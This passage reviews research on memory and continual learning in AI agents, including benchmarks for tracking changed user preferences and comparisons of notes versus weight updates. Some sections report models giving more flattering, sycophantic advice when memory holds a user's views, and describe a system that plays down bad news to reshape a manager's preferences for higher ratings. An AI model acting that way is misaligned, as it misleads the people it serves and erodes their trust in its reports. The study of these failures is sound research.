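Suppose the manager cuts the report to one page one week without explanation. The manager may now want short reports, or may just have been busy. Say there is a 10% chance that the lasting wish has changed. If it has, the manager will cut the report in 90% of weeks, and if not, in 10%. After $n$ weeks of cuts in a row, the odds that the wish has changed are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{n}.$$

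One cut raises the probability to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the manager instead keeps all four pages in the second week, the probability falls back to 10%. The calculation treats the weeks as independent, so it could be wrong in a busy month, and asking the manager would be faster.

*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea. The method keeps a short-run and a long-run average of traits such as length and tone, and treats a large gap between them as a sign of change. For example, the long-run average might move a tenth of the way towards the length of each new report. If three one-page reports follow months of four-page ones, that average falls only to about 3.2 pages, while the average of the last three reports is one page.

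Wording also helps a system tell a lasting rule ("one page from now on") from an exception ("one page today"). *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, excludes one-off requests from its list of stable preferences, along with requests about how to rewrite or summarise a particular text.

An assistant then has to store the decision in a form it can use later. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write each belief about a user as a record with four parts. The invoice agent's records might look like this.

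| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants four pages | Request in January | Manager's weekly report | Superseded in April |
| Wants one page | Request in April, and no complaints since | Manager's weekly report | Active |
| Wants every dispute listed | One request in May, before a meeting | That week's report only | Active |
| Has hospital appointments on Fridays | Remark in March | Timing of reports | Retracted in May |

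The scope keeps the May request from affecting June's reports and the one-page rule from affecting the auditor's copy. "Retracted" means the manager asked the agent to stop using the information, which may still be true. HabitusMem did better on two benchmarks than the other memory systems it was compared with. But its training examples were checked only for format, so it could have learned from some incorrect records.

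*TransMem* (2026) similarly retrieves the change itself, including what the user used to prefer, what replaced it, why and when. Marking the change is useful because an old statement can keep affecting a model after a new one has replaced it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how strongly eight models relied on each statement. Right after an update, all eight relied more on the new one. Four turns later, half relied more on the old one, and the rest showed no clear difference. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the old preference in 14.8% of answers. That rose to 36.7% when a reminder of the old preference, clearly labelled as out of date, appeared closer to the question. GPT-4o never made this mistake.

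### Do models notice that a preference has changed?

Early tests showed that models often ignored preferences that were in their context. Zhao and colleagues' PrefEval benchmark has 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. For example, a user might say they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. After only ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised o1-preview's score from 50% to 98%, so that model could find the preference but often didn't use it without the reminder.

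*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which tests models on user preferences that change over as many as 60 sessions. The leading models of the time scored about 50% overall. They scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but only 30–50% when they had to use the user's latest situation in a new answer.

PersonaMem-v3 is harder, with about 400,000 tokens of history per user across six apps. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7% overall. On questions about changed or expired preferences, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with a text summary it kept updating, but 56.9% with Mem0. No system scored above 60.3% at ranking posts before and after a short-term interest, such as planning a trip, expired.

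HorizonBench focuses on changes that the user never announces. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. A model reads six months of conversation and chooses among five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%.

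The bias towards old preferences is real but fairly small. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Much of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with change. The scores are also low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the full history.

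A smaller test gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes in preferences. Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than when they were given the whole history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Without that sentence, a majority of a three-person panel picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of a sample of 60 questions, although the panel had an easier task and knew the old preference.

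Better search is unlikely to fix this. A conversation about a promotion may not mention how the user likes to receive advice, so it doesn't resemble a later question about advice. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

### Applying a preference where it does not belong

An assistant can also know a current preference and use it at the wrong time. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand. In the first situation, they are at a market and want advice on which drink to buy. In the second, they have only enough credit for coffee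 from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 still told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they got both situations right in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs and used the preference in both in 71–92%. Choosing from four ready-made replies was easier, and the best model got 66.4% of pairs right. But even when a model chose correctly for both situations in a pair, it usually used the preference in both of its own written answers. Recognising that a preference doesn't apply is evidently easier than leaving it out of an answer.

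Turning personalisation down is only a partial solution. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that the models best at applying preferences where they were appropriate also applied them more often where they were not. Pulipaka and colleagues tried loading only memories that closely resembled the user's question. As they made the filter stricter, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

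### Does remembering a user make a model more flattering?

A model with information about a user's beliefs can also agree with the user too readily, which is called sycophancy. Training can cause sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update showed, and memory can cause it without any change to the weights.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from imaginary users and counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

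Real conversations have a similar effect on some models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people, then asked models for advice on personal disputes, both with and without access to those chats. Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely and GPT-4.1 Mini 16% more likely. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

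The effect can be much larger when the memory contains a mistake about the subject of the question. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used constructed conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then measured how often a model asked about the same subject switched from a correct answer to the user's view. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time with only Mem0's notes. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

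The main reason seems to be that the notes kept the user's claim but not the assistant's correction. Suppose the finance manager says that repairs count as equipment and the invoice agent explains why they do not. If the agent's notes recorded only that "the manager treats repairs as equipment", it would repeat the error the next month. With Mem0, the assistant's objections made little difference, but when the user admitted the mistake, the rate of sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Storing the assistant's replies or a summary of the whole exchange also reduced sycophancy, without making factual recall worse.

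PersistBench reports a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy caused by memory. This figure does not describe ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic.

### When the system changes what people want

The methods so far treat preferences as something for the system to discover, but its own behaviour can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting the reward depend on preferences $\theta_t$ that the system's actions $a_t$ can alter. In simplified form, with $s_t$ for the situation, a system might maximise

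$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{where } \theta_{t+1} \text{ depends on } \theta_t,\ s_t \text{ and } a_t.$$

Suppose the finance manager rates each month's reports out of ten. Frank reports always get 7. Cheerful ones that play down bad news get 5 for two months, then 9 once the manager has grown used to them. Over six months, frank reports total 42 points and cheerful ones 46, so a system that maximises ratings would write cheerful reports and change the manager's taste. By the manager's original standards, the cheerful reports would have totalled only 30.

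Judging everything by the original standards isn't satisfactory either, because people often welcome a change in their tastes. For instance, a manager might learn from the agent to read a more informative kind of chart. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

Even an agent that isn't trying to influence anyone can keep acting on an outdated preference. If it always sends one page, it never gets to see whether the manager would now keep a second page. It could ask occasionally, or offer a longer version.

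### A user's wishes and the system's own values

When an agent learns that the manager likes short reports, it updates what it knows about one person. Coming to believe that hiding debts from an auditor is acceptable would instead change the standards it uses to decide whether to help anyone.

Users can make the first kind of change in deployed assistants, for example by correcting ChatGPT's memories. The second kind would normally require changing the weights, which only the developer or a customer who fine-tunes the model can do.

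A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to endorse choices that it judged wrong without them, although its weights were the same in both cases.

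## How much do agents improve with experience in controlled tests?

A high or rising score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, so controlled tests measure its gain, the difference between its scores with and without past experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this comparison and released it in June 2026. For a sequence of $N$ problems, let $r_t$ be the system's score on problem $t$ with its past experience and $r_t^{0}$ its score on the same problem without it. The total gain is

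$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (r_t - r_t^{0}).$$

Since different tasks use different scales, the benchmark also divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r} - \bar{r}^{0}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{0}}.$$

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger system that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%. Without this adjustment, a strong system could look like a poor learner just because it had little left to gain.

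### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can work out from earlier problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. Conditions also change during the test. For example, the poker opponent switches between three fixed styles of play, and the bug-fixing task moves to a second software project.

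The table shows the normalised gain of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three kinds of memory: its whole history in the context window, a notepad that it rewrites as it works, and Claude Code, which compresses the history when it gets long. The figures for each domain are calculated from the raw totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

| Domain (number of problems) | What experience can reveal | Full history | Notepad | Claude Code |
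|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring (90) | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Bug fixing (19) | Where the main code and tests are | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Disease studies (20) | Which traits affect survival | 7% | 16% | −13% |
| Database questions (40) | How the database stores its data | 25% | 11% | 44% |
| Poker (120 hands) | How each opponent plays | 3% | −25% | 7% |
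| Sales forecasting (12) | How demand grows for each kind of product | 71% | 75% | 65% |
| Average | | 25.4% | 18.2% | 23.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average gain of the 12 systems tested, but this was only about a quarter of the possible improvement. ACE, which adds lessons to a playbook, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4. It was the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, about twice the cost of Sonnet 4.6 with its full history.

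Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory software. Their results support this for ACE but not for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and the full history 20.1%, at almost the same cost and with margins of error of several points. The sequences are also short enough to suit keeping the full history.

Results differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. The notepad was the best of the three for sales forecasting and by far the worst for poker. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands without any experience, but only 115 with its own notes. Notes on one opponent may have misled it against the next, though the published results don't establish the cause.

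A large gain can also come from a very poor starting point. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems because it did so badly without notes, but it also had the lowest score. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the highest score, but it did no better with experience than without it. A buyer therefore needs to see both the score and the gain.

The disease studies are the benchmark's closest test of consolidation. An agent reads data from five studies of an invented disease, each with a biased sample and its own variable names, and estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. It gets no scores along the way, so it can improve only by combining the studies. Experts judged that this was possible, but no system managed it reliably. In one run, when a later study lacked variables the agent had seen in earlier ones, such as family history, the agent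 decided that 28 of the groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate.

Agents also overreacted to recent results. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and decided it had overestimated New York's demand for a king-size bed frame. It then forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 in four years. Each score summarised 75 predictions, so it was weak evidence about any one product.

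### The database task, question by question

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong answer scores zero.

The eighth question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that has noted the right table and column can answer after one query and score 0.93. An agent without such notes needs two or three queries and would still score 0.87 or 0.80. Experience helps more when it prevents a wrong answer. For instance, the database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, so an agent that doesn't know this can be wrong by a factor of 100.

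Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{0.551 - 0.205}{1 - 0.205} \approx 44\%.$$

After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its notes gets an outdated answer and no error message. Another table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a replacement becomes the correct table to use.

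Asawa and colleagues use such changes to divide the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the part of the gain that comes from the first problem under each new set of conditions, when the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on. Plasticity is the part that comes from all the other problems. If $f$ is the share of problems that come first, and $\bar{r}_{\text{first}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{first}}^{0}$ are the average scores on them with and without experience, then

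$$\hat{g}_{\text{stability}} = f \cdot \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{first}} - \bar{r}_{\text{first}}^{0}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{0}}, \qquad \hat{g} = \hat{g}_{\text{stability}} + \hat{g}_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 come first, so $f = 2/40 = 0.05$. The agent has no experience at question 1, so its gain there should be about zero. Suppose experience raises its score on question 21 from 0.20 to 0.90, and its average score on the whole task without experience is 0.20. Its average gain on the two questions is then 0.35, and stability contributes $0.05 \times 0.35 / 0.80$, or about 2.2 percentage points.

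Everything else counts as plasticity, even when the agent answers question 30 with a fact it learned at question 5. The split therefore understates how much agents benefit from older knowledge, and the stability figure depends on very few problems. The split is still useful for comparing systems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, while Claude Code and systems that kept their full history generally adapted faster to new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no stability.

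*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines the notes and scripts that agents keep between game tasks. All three models tested divided their memory by task instead of reconciling old notes with new evidence, and outdated notes sometimes hurt their performance. An agent that failed to reconcile its notes in the database task might keep two descriptions of the same table without deciding which was current.

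### Newer models and card games

These scores are old by the standards of late 2026. In late November, the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, none of which used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures were slightly revised, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 24.1% both with its full history and in Claude Code.

BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough* offers some indirect evidence about a newer model. It summarises an article in which Lance Martin compared the notes three Claude models kept during the database task. Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and guesses, and rarely reused them. Opus 4.7 wrote a guide to the database and marked what it was unsure of, but checked a median of only about 17% of those points. In its best run, Fable 5 checked 22 of 30 and turned what it found into rules. Checked notes should be more useful, but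 the summary doesn't report how much any of the models improved.

Anthropic reported a different memory test when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model played Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. Access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Comparing play with and without memory is the right design, but the announcement gives neither the number of games nor the scores, so the gains could be 3 points against 1 or 30 against 10. Anthropic's Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) describes the model's other tests in detail but has no section on the game.

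Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved at another card game, Earthborne Rangers, when Epoch AI had them play it 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI gave them the rulebook and a card database, and encouraged them to take notes and to aim for high scores in the last fifth of the games. Their scores stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The models probably started out better than many inexperienced people would, so a single game would have made them seem better at learning than they were.

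The form of an agent's memory can matter as much as having one. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that an agent with structured memory won six of ten games, while two agents that kept a growing transcript each won none of five. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they also differed in ways other than memory. In Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, long transcripts did well.

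### Five assignments in a row

The largest test, *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, resembles office work more closely than these games do. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor design, and the agent must work out which later bug fixes affect it, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the design's security and finally write a notice for customers.

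More than 50 professionals wrote the ladders around five forms of knowledge that an agent can carry forward:

- tools and skills, such as how to run a simulator;
- data dependency, where a later assignment needs earlier results or files;
- strategy, including mistakes to avoid;
- user context, such as a colleague's preferences;
- domain knowledge, such as professional rules.

Every model had frozen weights, but the harness could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels when it could submit its work only once. In a separate run, an agent whose work failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could revise once. In that run, Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and revision added a median of 5.3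 percentage points.

That increase includes the effects of both the feedback and a second try. It is also weak evidence of lasting lessons, because an agent can use the feedback to correct the same piece of work. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, the most of any system, and finished 23 ladders instead of 8. Some of that gain may come from lessons it carried to later assignments, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

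*Continual Learning Exam* has no control run without memory, though it says that clearing the harness before each ladder would measure the value of knowledge kept between ladders. Even that control wouldn't measure what an agent learns within a ladder. Files and application records from earlier assignments in the ladder stay available, so a fresh copy of the agent might do well just by reading them.

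Success rates at successive levels can't replace the missing control, because by the last step only the ladders that suited the system were left. With feedback, a typical system passed the second level in 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. That rise could occur without any learning.

Poor results on later levels don't prove a failure to learn either. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement, and the average number of requirements rises from about 19 at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent with perfect memory and an independent 98% chance of meeting each requirement would pass the first level 68% of the time and the fifth 47% of the time.

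### When earlier work should help

A test can also make agents look like poor learners if its tasks have little in common. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks with sequences designed so that earlier answers, evidence or methods would be useful later. The designed sequences showed clearer differences in how well different kinds of memory helped agents learn. On ordinary sequences and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

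*ContinualSkillBench* also links its tasks and arranges them from easy to hard, with 100 tasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely between models and domains.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* identifies one reason memory can do harm. In a 12-round test of code repair, the researchers changed only which tasks could retrieve each skill, keeping the proposed skills and the rules for accepting them the same. This change alone determined whether a skill that worked on one type of bug raised or lowered overall performance.

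### A faster start for research agents

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents doing machine-learning research benefit from their earlier projects. Each agent worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of the agent kept its session and files throughout a series, while the other started afresh on every problem.

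Qin and colleagues scored the first working solution, the final one and how soon good solutions appeared. If $b(t)$ is the quality of the best solution found by time $t$ and $B$ is the time limit, the third score is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B b(t)\,dt.$$

For example, suppose both copies find a solution worth 0.80, the experienced one after 3 minutes and the fresh one after 12. Their scores are $0.80 \times 27/30 = 0.72$ and $0.80 \times 18/30 = 0.48$. The experienced copy scores 0.24 higher only because it was faster.

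The real results were similar. All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, with gains in $U$ ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. But only Sonnet 4.6 clearly finished with better solutions, by 7.6 points on average, while the other four changed by less than a point. Averaged over all the agents, the lead from experience shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit to 1.2 at the end.

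Most of the benefit came from a faster start. Kimi K3, for instance, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues counted only improvement after the first solution, the experienced copies of all five agents did worse than the fresh ones. Some experienced copies had better first solutions and so less room to improve, but there is no sign here that experience made them better at searching. A faster start is still valuable to an employer who pays for the agent's time or has a tight deadline.

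Comparing an agent's results with and without memory may not be enough to show that it benefits from relevant experience. On a series of energy-forecasting problems, Qin and colleagues cleared each agent's session but gave some agents cards summarising earlier experiments from the same series, some cards from an unrelated series, and some no cards. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved their final results by about as much with the unrelated cards as with the relevant ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from general advice, or just from having notes. This was a single series, and most comparisons in the study used one run per condition, so the result needs repeating. The invoice agent could be tested in a similar way, with its own notes in one run, another firm's notes in a second and no notes in a third.

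### Which abilities the tests measure

| Test | Abilities it mainly measures | Does it measure the effect of experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Factual memory and skill acquisition, with some consolidation | Yes |
| Slay the Spire | Skill acquisition | Yes, but without published scores |
| Continual Learning Exam | Factual memory, skill acquisition and preference updating | No |
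| AgentCL | Skill acquisition | Yes |
| Continual AutoResearch | Skill acquisition | Yes |

Only *Continual Learning Exam* includes preference updating, under user context, and its overall pass rate doesn't show how well agents do it. None of the tests isolates learning from sparse or delayed feedback. The card games come closest, since a poor early choice may cause a defeat much later, but the player still gets a result at the end of every game.

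None of these tests covers months of work. Sequences in Continual Learning Bench have at most 120 problems, and a series in Continual AutoResearch lasts only a few hours. *Continual Learning Exam* runs longest, at about 59 hours for Opus 5 with feedback, but it is the one test without a control. Xia and colleagues describe their MetaClaw benchmark as 44 simulated workdays, but each day in its main part has only 10 to 15 questions.

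All five tests in the table also keep the weights fixed, unlike MetaClaw. Asawa and colleagues hope other researchers will add weight-updating systems to Continual Learning Bench. The leaderboard had none in late November 2026, so it cannot yet show whether updating weights would do better than keeping notes on the same work.

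## Are separate memory tools enough, or must the weights change?

Without such a test, people debating whether the weights must change rely on arguments about what each kind of learning could do in principle and on smaller experiments that compare the two.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Lambert wrote that if developers just keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Lambert expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks doing so will produce a new type of AI.

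On this view, AI need not learn as people do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight, which people achieved with powerful engines and fixed wings rather than flapping ones. According to *Do we need models to be continuous learners?*, Lambert makes a similar argument using a Boeing 747.

For the invoice agent, the argument is that the model already knows accounting before the firm starts using it. Its context window holds the current job, a database holds suppliers' terms, and skill files and scripts hold the firm's methods. Every few months the developer releases a better model, which may have learned general lessons from many firms' work. The weights change only with these releases, and all customers get the same ones. The agent would need another way to learn only if a lesson couldn't wait for the next release, didn't fit in the context window and was too hard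 to write down. Notes also have the advantage that the agent can use them immediately and the firm can correct or delete them.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues fairly confidently that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also describes very long context as a possible route to continual learning, and reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year. The largest available context windows have grown much more slowly. Gemini 1.5 Pro could read two million tokens in 2024, and in January 2026 Transformer reported that the longest window was still one or two million.

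### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most proposals for continual learning only prevent a model from losing information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. Byrnes says that no system of notebooks could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert, and argues that a language model with frozen weights cannot make up for the lack of such learning.

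1. A real learning algorithm has a rule for permanently changing a system's adjustable numbers, so the system gets better the longer it runs. AlphaZero, for example, started from random play and became an expert at board games by playing against itself, with nobody to copy.
2. Language models get most of their ability by imitation, because pretraining teaches them to predict what people wrote next.
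3. Suppose a model trains on a complete record of another network learning the video game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then freezes the model and has it predict that network's moves.
4. To imitate the improvement as well as the moves, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its own temporary activity.
5. An ideal imitator that could search through every possible program would find the other network's learning algorithm and run it. A real model can only do what its fixed structure allows, and Byrnes doubts that this includes running a whole different learning algorithm at full scale.
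6. So the only practical way to get what a learning algorithm would know after a million steps is to run it for a million steps, changing real weights.

Byrnes concludes that a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to match someone who spends years building an entirely new field. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can stand in for a few steps of weight updates, and does not conclude that language models are stupid or can never become superintelligent.

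One commenter replied that in-context learning may approximate Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs. If $h$ is a hypothesis and $D$ the evidence, the rule is

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Byrnes answered that this is limited by the hypotheses the model can consider. If the model cannot represent the true hypothesis, $P(h)$ is zero, and no evidence will raise it. The commenter then suggested repeatedly learning a little in context, turning what was learned into training text, and updating the weights. In the post, Byrnes allows that such a system might work, but argues that the learning would then come from the training program and not from imitation.

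Another commenter asked why an agent with a database would not count as continual learning, since the database might come to hold the useful contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks. Byrnes had no objection to calling it that, but said the post was about a different kind. In some research, models trained on records of other systems learning seem to keep improving with their weights frozen. Byrnes has read three such papers and thinks the idea doesn't really work.

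The argument is most convincing for a model working alone. But an agent with a computer can write a learning program and run it, and the model's fixed structure doesn't limit what that program can learn. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like the writing step when it wrote its own chess engine. Byrnes could fairly say that the program would then be doing the learning, but an employer might not care. The argument also concerns years of open-ended discovery, such as founding a new science, which few jobs require.

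### Could a model from 1930 learn modern science by reading?

Byrnes also imagines putting a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science into a model's context window, and thinks the model would "absolutely not" be able to criticise the field and build on it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie makes Byrnes's example easier to picture because its training text contains nothing about the transistor or the structure of DNA.

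People who share Byrnes's doubts have proposed a thought experiment. Suppose someone wants useful scientific ideas from Talkie. They could train it on modern text, or fill a ten-million-token context window with the breakthroughs it missed. Training seems much more likely to work. Ten million tokens is only about 125 novels, or one part in 26,000 of Talkie's original training data.

Levine and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with Python, a modern programming language. They showed models trained on old text a few Python functions, then gave them 100 tries at writing each of several new ones. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with model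 size, and models of the same design trained on web text did far better.

This is good evidence that what a model can learn from its context depends on what it learned before. It is weaker evidence that context could never teach a new field, because Talkie is small and a few examples contain much less than a textbook. Most workplaces also don't resemble the thought experiment. The invoice agent's model was already trained on a great deal of writing about accounting, so the firm only has to teach it the local details.

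### A world too large for a fixed model

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. Their "big world hypothesis", which they explain to Sequoia Capital, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. On this view, an agent's knowledge must be a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. The agent therefore has to learn again when it moves or the world changes.

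Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed wants AI systems to be able to adapt in the same way when something that was true for twenty years stops being true. More context lets a model respond to a new situation, but only in ways it has already learned.

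The interviewers suggested that shared skills could stay in the weights while each user's information went into the context. Javed agreed that some of that information could, but said the weights must still change. He also considered pooled training like Cursor's insufficient, because a user who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. He and Sutton propose giving every weight its own learned step size, so that a new lesson changes a few weights a lot and most of them very little. Javed said developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use this method.

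The hypothesis is a strong argument that a useful agent must keep adapting, but it doesn't establish where the adaptation has to happen. A file of suppliers' terms is also an approximation tuned to one small part of the world, and the agent can revise it every day. An agent could not learn to walk from a file, but walking is a physical skill, and the hypothesis alone doesn't show how much office work is like it.

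### Combining fast notes with slow training

In their March 2026 proposal for modular memory, Dorovatas and colleagues reject both relying on a frozen model with a store of notes and training the model after every experience. The notes either grow without limit or have to be compressed until something important is lost, and a frozen model cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its work. Training after every experience risks forgetting and instability.

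Their design has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. While the agent works, it saves what it learns in long-term memory and retrieves it when needed. Occasionally, when it has gathered enough and nobody is waiting, it replays those memories to train the core model. This training is meant to extract general lessons and improve skills, not to make the model memorise every record. The system also tidies its long-term memory. For the invoice agent, the packaging supplier's terms would stay in long-term memory, while training on months of reconciliations might improve the core model. The proposal has no experiment behind it and leaves open how the system should decide what to train on.

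In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen describes two possible paths. On the first, existing methods are enough, and researchers mainly have to improve how a system moves from writing notes to retrieving them and later training on them. The practical obstacles are shrinking, because developers can get the same performance from ever smaller models. But a model can't read every note at once, and nobody can train it on every conversation. If those limits turn out to matter, the second path is to remove the fixed boundary between context and weights, so that several kinds of learning work together across all timescales. Nested Learning is an early attempt at this.

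### What models learn from reading and from training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on information often teaches it less than putting the same information in its context, which complicates the case for changing weights. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, either in its context or through fine-tuning. When the facts were in context, the model was almost always right about who had directed a given film. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, because it had learned the connection only from director to film.

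The researchers then had a model read the facts and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training text. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as reading, and sometimes better. If the invoice agent's firm trained it on a plain list of suppliers and their terms, the agent might be unable to say which suppliers allow 30 days. It would do better if it first worked out what followed from the list and the firm added those inferences to the training text.

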